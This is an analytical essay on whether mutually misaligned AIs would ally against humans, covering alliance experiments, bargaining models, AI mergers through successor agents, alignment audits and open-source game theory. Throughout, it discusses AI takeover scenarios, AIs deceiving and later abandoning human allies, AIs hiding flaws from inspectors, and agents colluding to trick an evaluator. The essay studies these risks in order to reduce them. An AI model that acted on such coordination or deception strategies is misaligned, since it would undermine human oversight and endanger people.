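| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| One ally gets 70%, the other 30% | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, with private statements of intent | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, with public statements of intent | 14.4% | 25.4% |

All these divisions lay inside the bargaining range, so nobody who cared only about money should have voted to fight. An ally offered the 30 percent share could accept a certain 135 tokens, while fighting was worth only about 60, because former allies spent about 165 tokens each in the later fight. Yet allies offered the small share were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than allies offered half, even though the computer had decided at random who would get less. Many people apparently dislike having less than a partner enough to give up money to avoid it, so the range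 of divisions that real victors accept may be much narrower than you would predict from the costs of war.

The threat of a later fight also weakened the alliance beforehand. Allies each spent about 54 tokens against the opponent when the division was equal, but about 17 fewer, a drop of nearly a third, when they knew it would be unequal. The first experiment had found no significant drop, but it was too small to rule out one of this size. Ke and colleagues' later paper describes the first experiment as having found such an effect, but the earlier paper does not report one.

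In two versions, each ally had to make a non-binding statement before the war about whether it intended to split the prize or fight. Members of winning alliances still fought each other about as often as they did without any statements. In public, 89 percent said they would split, compared with 81 percent in private, which suggests that some allies were hiding their intentions.

Public honesty also hurt the ally. When it openly said that it meant to fight its partner, the partner spent about 31 fewer tokens against their common opponent. This gives an ally that plans to turn on its partner a good reason to lie, so the partner has good reason to discount whatever it says.

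How the allies had behaved during the war mattered more. The more an ally had contributed compared with its partner, the more likely it was to vote for a fight. A gap of 100 tokens raised the chance by about 10 percentage points. The ally may have felt entitled to a larger share or wanted to punish its partner for free-riding. Free-riding can therefore help cause the later fight as well as weaken the alliance against its enemy.

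In both experiments the computer assigned people to alliances, and nobody could refuse. Assigning alliances lets researchers separate the effect of the rules from people's reasons for choosing particular partners, which they can rarely do with real alliances. But neither experiment tested whether the prospect of a later fight stops alliances from forming. Konishi and Pan mention a 2015 experiment by Herbst and colleagues in which players could choose whether to ally, but its rules required the winners to split the prize equally, so those players did not face a later fight.

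## Would AIs that foresaw a falling-out still ally against humans?

Unlike the students in Ke and colleagues' experiments, AI systems might be able to refuse their partners. Suppose several companies each build a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. These AIs may have different goals from one another as well as from humans. Some people hope these differences would keep them from allying against humans, because each would expect to fight its partners over whatever they gained.

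Nobody has seen such an alliance form or break up, so the debate relies on reasoning, historical comparisons and a few simulations.

### The argument and its premises

The hope depends on four premises:

1. The AIs have different goals, and each would gain from controlling more than the others.
2. If they beat humans, they could not divide control without a costly fight.
3. Each of them foresees this before deciding whether to join.
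4. The expected loss makes joining worse than the alternative, such as continuing to work for humans.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that there may never be rival AI factions, in a comment under *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a forum discussion of an essay by the economist Robin Hanson. The AIs could be copies of one model, or developers could have trained them in such similar ways that they want similar things. AIs with the same goal would have no gains to divide among themselves.

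The second is plausible but not certain, because two victors who would both lose by fighting can usually find a division they both prefer to fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives three reasons humans and AIs might fail to find one. AI capabilities are hard to measure, they can rise suddenly, and the two sides lack shared reference points, such as borders and cities, for limiting a war. AIs dealing with one another would also face the first two problems, but probably not the third, since they have more in common with each other than with humans.

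The Balkan allies of 1912 had conflicting aims and expected to quarrel, but they still formed their League. Foreseeing a falling-out is therefore not enough to prevent an alliance, and the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise.

### How much a later fight would deter

An AI gains by joining the alliance if

*p(s − c) + (1 − p)L > V*

Here *p* is the chance that the alliance beats humans, *s* is the share the AI expects to win, and *c* is what it expects to lose in the later conflict. *L* is its payoff if the alliance fails, and *V* is the value of not joining.

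Suppose an alliance of two AIs has an even chance of winning, each would get half of everything, their later conflict would reduce the value of each half from 0.5 to 0.3, and failure is worth nothing. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to each AI, compared with 0.25 if they could divide their winnings peacefully. The later conflict therefore changes an AI's decision only if *V* lies between 0.15 and 0.25. If *V* is lower, the AI joins anyway, and if it is higher, the AI would stay out even if it trusted its partner completely.

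The width of this range is *p* × *c*, so a later fight matters less when victory is unlikely. If the alliance had a 10 percent chance of winning, the later fight would reduce the value of joining by only 0.02. The alliance would be unattractive mainly because humans would probably defeat it.

*V* may also be very low, since an AI whose developers are about to replace it may expect little from staying loyal. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that misaligned AIs would lose their last chance of taking control once humans had a superintelligence that shared human goals. If the AIs were helping to build it, they would be most tempted to ally just before they finished.

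The value of staying out also depends on what the other AIs do. Suppose staying out is worth 0.2 to an AI if nobody attacks. If it expects the others to attack without it, and they have a 40 percent chance of winning and leaving it nothing, staying out is worth only 0.12. Joining, at 0.15, is then the better choice, even though the AI expects to fight its partners later. Fear of a falling-out therefore deters an attack best when each AI believes the others share that fear, or when an AI that stays out can warn humans in time.

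Some writers on AI risk expect distrust to break up an alliance of AIs before it attacks humans. If striking first would give an AI a lasting advantage, each would have a reason to turn on its partners early, especially one that was falling behind. The others might also help humans stop any AI that came close to taking control alone. This distrust would prevent a stable alliance, but it could also lead AIs that expected to be weaker later to attack recklessly, as Bulgaria did when it attacked its allies in 1913.

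### Do the strong bargain more easily with each other?

In the 2023 forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that powerful parties, even ones that hate each other, often work together to exploit weak ones. His examples include colonists from rival nations and oligarchs who share control of a country. Ruthenis thinks they succeed because they communicate more quickly and fully with one another than with their victims.

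Ruthenis imagines a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, but the two rivals meet many times between the tribe's meetings with that nation. They work out what the tribe is planning and bargain over other matters too. Eventually the second nation makes a better offer, and the two settle at the tribe's expense. Humans would be in the tribe's position if AIs could exchange offers much faster than people could follow.

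Fast communication helps the strong reach an agreement but does not make them keep it. Serbia and Bulgaria spent four months negotiating their frontier and went to war over it the next year. Besides fast communication, Ruthenis expects AIs to be able to check one another's intentions or merge their goals, which would make their agreements more reliable.

A reader replied that colonial powers mostly competed and fought with each other, while local peoples allied with one side or another. Ruthenis asked how often this left the colonised better off. The reader answered that outcomes varied greatly: the Cherokee, for example, did much better than the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose.

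In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Kokotajlo accepts that European powers fought each other constantly but points out that they still divided much of the world between them. He mentions the Boxer Rebellion in China, which eight powers sent troops to suppress together in 1900. Four years later two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war over Manchuria, which Russian troops had occupied during the rebellion. The eight were already rivals when they joined forces, and their later wars did not help the Chinese government they had defeated.

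European history also supports Ruthenis. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland despite distrusting one another, and the powers that quarrelled at Vienna still did not restore most of the small German states. Rivalry among powerful states was not enough to protect weaker ones, especially when the powerful states could compensate each other with other people's land.

But AIs would start from a different position from the European powers. Someone replying to Kokotajlo, apparently Hanson himself, doubts that AIs would naturally form a coalition, because humans are building them and placing them in human society, each to serve particular people or firms. Kokotajlo answers by imagining an island, Atlantis, whose people hire European workers but forbid themselves to learn European science. After three centuries, Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run the economy. Kokotajlo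 thinks the islanders would probably lose control even though the Europeans had arrived as servants.

The story is a good warning against relying on AIs' initial position. But it is weaker evidence that AIs would act together, because a society can lose control to newcomers who compete with one another.

### Would an AI prefer a human ally?

The reader who criticised Ruthenis expected AIs that partly shared human goals to side with humans, and fully misaligned AIs to form a counter-alliance of convenience. The reader compared the counter-alliance to Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which would probably have fallen out if they had won.

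An AI might also choose a human ally for selfish reasons, as Skaperdas's model of three players with fixed strengths can show. In this example, the players are two equally strong AIs and a weaker human side. Any two can ally against the third, and the winners then fight each other. The table uses his formula with a power of 2, the case in which alliances benefit their members, and gives each AI a strength of 2.

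| Human strength | An AI's chance alone | Allied with the other AI | Allied with humans | Humans' chance when allied with one AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 47% | 55% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 54% | 0.5% |

Each AI does better by allying with humans than with the other, equally strong AI, because humans will be much easier to beat in the second fight. Humans also gain a little from the alliance, since their chance alone would be 11 percent in the first row. In this model, expecting a falling-out keeps the AIs from allying with each other, but humans are still in danger from the AI they ally with.

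Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion by asking who would get "voted off the island next". All but one of the AIs might join humans to defeat the remaining one. The allies would then have to choose the next target, and humans would be falling further behind. He expects rival AIs to recruit human supporters, often by lying, and to abandon them once the AIs have settled their conflict. He thinks humans would eventually become a burden to any side that had to protect them.

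The model leaves out that burden and any trust between the players. An AI might prefer another AI that it could trust to share peacefully over a human ally it would have to deceive. But the deterrence argument assumes that AIs cannot trust each other to share peacefully. If that is right, humans may be more attractive partners than Ruthenis expects, at least until they become too weak to matter.

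### Whose promises are more believable?

Humans would have a better chance if they could offer AIs a reliable alternative. In July 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden debated this in the comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. The post reproduces the programmer Vitalik Buterin's criticism of a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over the world.

Finnveden suggested that AIs from separate companies might all turn out misaligned and cooperate to overthrow humans. Davidson asked why they would ally with each other rather than with some group of humans. Humans can openly offer the AIs deals, and a single AI that accepted one could expose all the others.

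Davidson also argued that humans can make more believable promises, because they have legal institutions they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a takeover would be preparing to break the law and deceive people, so their partners would have little reason to trust them. He compared this to revolutionary movements that turn on themselves after destroying the rule of law.

Finnveden replied that the AIs would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so they would not need to trust each other's promises. He accepted that a coordinated takeover would be meaningfully less likely if this were very difficult to arrange.

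Judging by history, it can work for a while. Serbia and Greece settled their border this way in 1913, but most members of the Delian League lost their bargaining power as the Athenian fleet grew. AIs would face a similar danger if one improved faster than the rest, because it might soon be able to dominate the others even if the arrangement had left them equal at the start. Finnveden's answer is therefore strongest if the AIs' capabilities have stopped changing quickly.

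The two also discussed how much humans would have to offer. Davidson pointed out that a small share of future resources might be enough for an AI with diminishing returns, meaning that it values each extra unit less than the one before. In the earlier example, suppose that two AIs fight after beating humans, each with an even chance of winning, and the fight destroys 40 percent of everything. Each AI then has one chance in four of ending up with the remaining 60 percent.

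| How the AI values resources | Certain share as good as joining, if the victors will fight | If they will divide peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 15% | 25% |
| By the square root of its share | 4% | 12.5% |

If AIs expect to fight each other after defeating humans, humans would need to offer either kind of AI a smaller share of resources to keep it loyal. The reduction is proportionally larger for an AI with diminishing returns, which has little reason to risk a secure share on winning two wars in a row. An AI that values every unit of resources equally would still want 15 percent of everything, which Finnveden thinks humans are unlikely to offer credibly.

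These figures assume that the AI fully believes the offer. If it saw only an even chance that humans would keep their word, and expected nothing otherwise, the shares in the first column would rise to 30 and 15 percent. Human legal institutions would then be valuable, but only if they protected AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They propose giving AIs basic rights to make contracts and hold property. Humans could therefore have the legal advantage Davidson describes, but they mostly do not have it yet.

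Finnveden put the chance that humans would make AIs generous offers below 50 percent, even if such offers could prevent a takeover. Davidson conceded that very capable AIs would eventually learn to make useful deals while humans might not, but replied that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement. Finnveden agreed that such an offer might satisfy an AI that wanted little, but thought a few people could not give AIs legal rights that later governments would be unlikely to reverse.

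He also warned that once AIs became capable enough, humans would probably be unable to judge which ones were misaligned. An AI that offered to expose a plot might then be lying to get rid of a rival. Davidson thought some evidence would still be easy for people to understand. This disagreement matters because humans cannot reward honest informers they cannot identify.

### Would AIs respect human property?

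AIs might also leave humans alone because they want to protect their own property. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even an easy theft becomes unattractive if it weakens the rules that protect everyone's property, because the thief then has to worry about being the next victim. This worry might be strongest for AIs that newer models would soon overtake.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting humans'. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Likewise, one AI need not distrust another for taking human property, as long as both understand that their agreement covers only AIs.

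This reply is convincing about what AIs could do, since European states kept treaties with each other while taking land from peoples they considered outside those rules. But every AI has to expect the others to respect the boundary. It is easy to draw a line between humans and AIs, but also between old AIs and new ones. An old AI might therefore support protection for humans as the safest way to protect itself, provided enough other AIs also feared being excluded.

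AIs may also have less to gain from attacking humans as humans become weaker. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This argument applies best to AIs that see humans mainly as a danger, and less well to AIs that want the land, energy and materials humans are using.

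### Would defeated humans hold the winners together?

A defeated enemy that remains strong can stop the victors from fighting each other, as Phillips and Wolford found for states. Humans could be such an enemy if they survived with factories, computer chips and the knowledge to build new AIs. If the victorious AIs fought each other, humans might build a rival AI and recover control.

Humans might not be strong enough for this. In the same discussion as Davidson and Finnveden, the commenter Viliam argued that a few survivors in hiding would hardly matter, because the AIs would notice any serious attempt to rebuild. In the earlier example of a rising victor, the defeated side needed more than a 37.5 percent chance of taking everything back. Scattered survivors without AIs of their own would have a far lower chance.

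Mohseni gives a more general reason for doubt. In this model, humans have two sources of leverage over an AI that does not care about them. The AI may need something humans supply, such as labour, or humans may be able to damage it. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive for humans, so that they need only a tenth of the total to live as well as before. An AI that no longer needs humans will agree to leave them that tenth only if, without an agreement, they could destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce with all the resources. As the AI becomes more capable, the same damage is a smaller fraction of its output.

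Mohseni assumes that human leverage shrinks in this way and does not derive it from the model. AIs that still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories would have more reason to avoid a war that disrupted those facilities. Humans would then remain a serious threat for some time after losing political control.

That threat could also divide the winners. Any AI that expected to lose a dispute could recruit humans and give them resources, as Britain and Austria turned to defeated France in January 1815. The other AIs might attack early to prevent this. A victor that expected a new rival AI might also fight before the rival was ready. Defeated humans, like France, would therefore hold the winners together only while no winner could recruit them.

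As a third choice, the winners could remove the threat together before dealing with each other. States seldom managed this against a great power such as France, but very capable AIs might find it easier against humans. Humans would be in the most danger if they were strong enough to alarm the winners but too weak to resist them.

Human resilience could even make the original alliance more attractive. It would lower the AIs' chance of winning, but it might also reassure them that they would stay together afterwards. In the first example, if the chance of victory fell from 50 to 40 percent and the expected loss from later conflict fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the value of joining would rise from 0.15 to 0.18. If the chance of victory fell to 30 percent, with the same drop in expected loss, the value would be only 0.135. Making a takeover much harder is therefore a safer deterrent than hoping to make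 trouble for the winners.

### Theory and experiments so far

Few researchers have studied how AI allies might fall out. Goldstein describes how AIs could move from small joint projects to something like a government, but his explanation of war with humans is meant to apply equally to one powerful AI and to a union of different ones, so it leaves out quarrels within the union. Most of Mohseni's results also treat all AIs as one party. Where the model includes different AIs, they compete to spread and do not form alliances. The most direct arguments about AI coalitions are in forum posts and comments, which rarely specify how likely or damaging the later conflict would have to be to prevent an alliance.

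Experiments with current AI agents do not fill this gap. In Emergence World, a simulated town, ten agents based on language models could work, vote, steal and attack one another, and nothing enforced the rules. Five towns ran for up to 15 simulated days. The Grok 4.1 Fast town lost all ten agents within four days amid extreme violence. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, but with little violence. All ten survived in the Gemini 3 Flash town, despite conflict, and three survived in a town with a mixture of models. Each town was run only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

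In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town and ran it 79 times with Grok agents. In one of their four studies, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and the simulation punished offenders. One agent, whose instructions encouraged it to offend, committed at least 86 percent of the crimes. It received 54 of the 57 punishments and usually offended again within about an hour of simulated time. If more capable AIs also ignored predictable costs, the third premise would fail, because a foreseeable falling-out would not affect their choices.

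In another study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town and cheated. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes and rejected all 42 complaints against them. The other agents did not unite against what looked like a common threat. They kept filing complaints but never proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

This result offers little reassurance. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used one family of models, one dominant offender and short runs, and they tested an enforcement system they had helped design. The agents may not have noticed the cheating. They also had no human opponent to defeat together and no spoils to divide afterwards. A more relevant experiment would give agents with conflicting goals a common opponent in a simple game, let them refuse to ally, and vary whether the winners had to fight over the prize.

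## Could AIs settle the division of spoils by merging?

If several AIs could merge into one after defeating humans, they would have no spoils to fight over. The blogger Scott Alexander described such a deal in "The Hour I First Believed". According to Issawiki's page on the post, he published it on April Fool's Day, and it is mainly about cooperation across the multiverse. People who have since taken the deal seriously call it a value handshake.

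Alexander imagines two very capable AIs, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien-built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they can replace themselves with a single AI that pursues a 60–40 mixture of the two goals. They thereby avoid losses that could leave them too weak to resist a third party. Merging may also serve both goals better than splitting the universe would, because a single AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits.

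The idea is older than Alexander's post. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of that work, but staff may pursue their own interests instead of the company's. Dai argued that AIs could merge without that drawback. They would build a new AI to maximise a weighted average of their goals, check its goals while they built it, and hand over everything they owned to it. Any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single AI.

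### Dividing resources, changing goals or building a successor

Discussions of merging often mix up three arrangements, which deal with different parts of the commitment problem.

The AIs could keep their own goals and agree to divide the resources, as Serbia and Bulgaria agreed to divide Macedonia. The agreement would settle who gets what but would do nothing to make either AI honor it.

They could instead rewrite their own goals so that both want the same combination of their original goals. An AI that has really changed no longer gains by breaking the agreement. But each would do best if only the other changed, so each has a reason to pretend to change. Dai thought a trusted third party might check the changes, but noticed that this could fail when only two groups of AIs were left.

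The AIs could instead build a successor agent and transfer their resources to it. Each of them can still back out until the successor holds most of the resources. After that, the successor can enforce their agreement on dividing the spoils, regardless of what its makers want.

| Arrangement | Does an AI gain by breaking the deal? | What could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Divided resources | Yes, if it becomes stronger | Only the other AI |
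| Changed goals | No, if the change is real | Nothing needs to |
| Successor agent | Possibly, until the handover is well advanced | The successor, once it is strong enough |

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai further concluded that AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans cannot count on those laws for protection. This weakens the hope that AIs would respect human property in order to protect their own. Dai also thought that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that does not. Human control would then put an AI at a disadvantage against rivals that could merge, but it would also obstruct a merger while it lasted.

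### What a weighted sum of goals does

Alexander's 60–40 mixture sounds like a 60–40 division, but a successor that maximises a weighted sum may produce something very different. Suppose the first AI's goal receives a share *x* of all resources and the second's receives the rest. The successor chooses *x* to maximise

*0.6 × U₁(x) + 0.4 × U₂(1 − x)*

where *U₁* and *U₂* measure how much each AI values its share.

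| How both AIs value resources | First AI's goal gets | Second AI's goal gets |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 100% | 0% |
| By the square root of the amount | 69% | 31% |
| By the logarithm of the amount | 60% | 40% |

If value is proportional to resources, each unit of resources adds 0.6 to the total when it serves the first goal and 0.4 when it serves the second, so the successor gives every unit to the first. An AI that valued each extra thumbtack as much as the last would get no thumbtacks, so it should refuse the merger and take its chances in a war. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because the first goal gets everything if its weight is above one half and nothing if its weight is below. At exactly one half, the successor has no reason to prefer one division to another.

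With logarithmic value, the best division is where 0.6/*x* equals 0.4/(1 − *x*), which gives 60 percent. But because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, an AI with such values would accept any secure share, however small, to avoid a war that might leave it with nothing. So the AIs for which a weighted sum works best are the least likely to fight anyway.

The weights also mean nothing until the AIs agree on a common scale for value. An AI can double the value it assigns to every outcome without changing any of its choices. If the second AI did this, its weight of 0.4 would have the effect of 0.8, and in the proportional case the successor would make only thumbtacks. So the AIs still have to bargain, over the weights and the scale instead of territory.

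AIs that value resources proportionally could instead tell the successor to spend 60 percent of its resources on one goal and 40 percent on the other. This partition gives each AI what Alexander seems to have had in mind. They could also hold a lottery, with a 60 percent chance that the successor pursues only the first goal and otherwise only the second. The lottery gives each AI the same amount on average, and it also works when splitting resources would defeat both goals, for example if each requires a huge project that is worthless half-finished.

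The loser of a lottery would be tempted to ignore the result. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) assumes a machine that draws a random number at the start and follows the result permanently. If the AIs handed their resources to such a machine before the draw, the loser would have nothing left to fight with.

Combining goals is most useful when the AIs value resources differently. Suppose the north of a territory is worth 8 to the first AI and 2 to the second, while the south is worth 2 to the first and 8 to the second. Splitting each region 60–40 gives the first AI 6 and the second 4, as does the lottery on average. A successor that maximises the weighted sum of their goals uses the north for the first AI's goal and the south for the second's, so each gets 8. Two separate AIs could reach the same result by trading land, but each would have to trust the other to respect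 the new border.

### Weights that shift as predictions come true

Fixed weights cause another problem if the parties disagree about what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

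If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 27, because each sees a 90% chance of getting a cake worth 30. Both prefer this beforehand, although one of them will get nothing. No robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

Critch and Russell proved that any arrangement that can't be improved for one party without hurting another must work like this bet. The machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the machine then observes. The weights stay fixed only if the parties share the same beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published a version of the result at a leading machine-learning conference, in *Negotiable Reinforcement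 Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

The shift can be large. Suppose two AIs agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first gives some event a 20 percent chance while the second gives it 80 percent. If the event happens, the weights become 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. With logarithmic values, the division moves from 60–40 to about 27–73.

This makes a merger more attractive beforehand but harder to uphold afterwards. Critch and Russell add the condition that the parties must still be willing to keep the agreement once their bets are settled. Two AIs that had already been replaced by a successor would have no choice, but an AI that kept some forces in reserve would have a new reason to use them. The result also assumes that each party knows what the other really believes. AIs that shared all their evidence might disagree less, which would make fixed weights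 more suitable.

### Could the AIs trust their successor?

In AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander and Kokotajlo helped write, two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, merge by jointly designing a successor called Consensus-1 that inherits goals from both. In a response to the scenario, the forum writer Gatlen doubts that the weaker AI could check whether the stronger one was deceiving it. Like a used-car buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one, the weaker AI might demand so much compensation for the risk that no deal was possible.

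Dai would reply that checking a new AI during construction is much easier than finding out what an existing one is running. That is plausible if both sides understand the design. Checking helps less if one side is so far ahead that it could hide a flaw in a design the other can inspect.

Each AI would also be tempted to rig the successor in its own favour. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* accepts this, but points out that even humans complete joint projects such as treaties. It suggests that cryptography might let the AIs approve the successor only if it has the promised goals. Cryptography can confirm that a machine is running the program both sides approved, but somebody still has to establish what goals that program has.

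Gatlen's most basic objection is that an AI's values are fused with the rest of its network, so they would be hard to extract and put into another AI. Gatlen's intuition is that there is a 90 percent chance the American AI would need more than a year to transfer its own values with over 99 percent accuracy. The difficulty is a real obstacle to merging, because the successor can't pursue a weighted sum of both sets of goals unless it has them in a form it can use.

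The AIs might avoid this difficulty by not copying their goals. In AI 2027, an AI that can't work out which of its drives are its real goals builds a successor to keep the original AI safe and let it grow, and leaves the details for later. Two AIs could similarly build a successor that only guards a border. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such an agreement, in which three AIs divide outer space into shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent and design an AI to enforce the division. The enforcer has to know where each share ends, but not what its owner wants to do there. This gives up some of the gains from combining goals, but it is probably the most practical form of merger.

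### Checking an AI's goals today

Even an AI border guard must have the goal of guarding the border, so its makers would need some way to check its goals. Researchers are working on a similar problem in alignment audits, where they investigate whether a model that seems well behaved is secretly pursuing a misaligned goal. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes how Marks and colleagues introduced the practice by deliberately training a misaligned model and measuring how well different techniques helped expose it. *AuditBench* (2026) likewise evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

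One common technique is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Spilling the Beans* points out that a probe can show whether a model has a misaligned goal, but not what the goal is. The paper instead trains models to report their own goals.

A merger would require more than either method is designed to provide. If value is proportional to resources, a successor that weights one AI's goals at 0.51 and the other's at 0.49 would give everything to the first, so the AIs would need to know exactly what the successor wanted. They would also have to look for a flaw that one of them might have planted and be trying to hide. AI 2027 says it is impossible today to build an AI that reliably carries out such a compromise, but expects it to be easy once somebody has solved the problem of aligning very capable AIs.

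### Hidden strength and bluffing

Alexander's deal also assumes that both AIs know each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of everything, and the second AI thinks the first has a 60 percent chance of winning. The second expects to get 32 percent by fighting, so it would let the first have up to 68 percent. But if the first has a secret weapon that raises its chance to 90 percent, it expects to get 72 percent by fighting and will reject that offer. Claiming to have the weapon wouldn't prove that it exists, and revealing it might let the second AI find a defence.

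The AIs could build an inspector that examines their secrets and reports only the odds. They would have to trust the inspector almost as much as a successor, so this would work only if they had already solved most of the verification problem.

Bargaining can also reward threats. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent but get three quarters of space, because their opponent, which is loyal to humans, cares much more than they do about avoiding a destructive war. AIs that expected to merge would therefore have a reason to build weapons first, and building them would use up some of the resources the merger was meant to save.

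### The gap between victory and merger

*A Common-Sense Case* concedes that AIs could not build their successor while humans were still in the way. They would have to win first and then remain at peace until they had finished the successor. During that time they would have the same reasons to fall out as any other victorious allies.

AI 2027 suggests that the AIs hand over to their successor gradually, with each side replacing its own machines while the other watches. Suppose two AIs start with 100 units of strength each. Once both have replaced 30 percent, an AI that broke the deal would have 70 units against the other AI's 70 and the successor's 60. Before the handover, it would have faced even odds. Betrayal therefore becomes less attractive at every step, and an AI that preferred the deal to war at the start has no reason to change its mind halfway. Either side could hide some machines,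 but the successor would search for them once it ran most of that side's infrastructure.

The calculation reverses if one AI has secretly made the successor loyal to itself, because that AI would then have 130 units against 70. A gradual handover therefore works well against open betrayal but makes sabotage more dangerous.

Merging also takes time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it takes nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only the successor. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips and search for hidden datacentres. The scenario's author accepts that the agreement could have collapsed at any point during this period. AIs that had already defeated humans would need their own inspectors to do the work that humans do in the scenario.

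Earlier in the same scenario, two of the AIs cooperate without a successor because neither can seize power alone. Their cooperation rests on the equal fear that Mytilene's envoys described to the Spartans, and it fails in the same way if one ally becomes stronger than the other.

Even the possibility of a merger makes a later falling-out less of a deterrent to joining an alliance. In the previous section's first example, joining was worth 0.15 to an AI that expected a later fight and 0.25 to one that expected a peaceful division. With an even chance of avoiding the fight by merging, joining would be worth 0.20.

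The gap may also disappear if humans agree to the merger. In both scenarios the AIs present the successor to the public as a way to enforce peace between countries, and governments help to install it. In AI 2027 the AIs win this way, so there is no period after their victory without a successor. Both stories are fictional forecasts, and they assume that the AIs can deceive almost everyone. But they reveal a real weakness in the argument that AIs would have to survive the gap, since humans might close it for them.

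### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might not need a successor if they could make believable promises directly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that can read one another's code before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players would normally defect.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It defects if its opponent's code differs at all, so neither side gains by cheating. But it also defects against a friendly program written slightly differently.

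DupocBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In 2022 Critch and colleagues showed that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed the theory in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

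They then gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible. It also helped cooperative programs spread when better-performing programs became more common. With no information, the programs played the ordinary game.

In principle, AIs could use such programs to keep to a division of spoils while they built a successor, or instead of building one. But proofs about a large neural network are much harder to find than proofs about a short program. Each AI would also need to know that the code it had read was the code its rival was running everywhere.

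Language models can already play a simple version of these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs that their opponents could read. Some of the programs were cooperative, but others were deceptive even though opponents could read their code.

Duclaux and colleagues also cite reports of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others. Those agents shared a goal, so the incident is weak evidence about AIs with different goals.

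Duclaux and colleagues conclude that developers should control how much AIs can learn about one another. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the need for better audits. Developers need tools that reveal an AI's goals so they can catch misaligned AIs, but misaligned AIs that got hold of the same tools could use them to trust each other.
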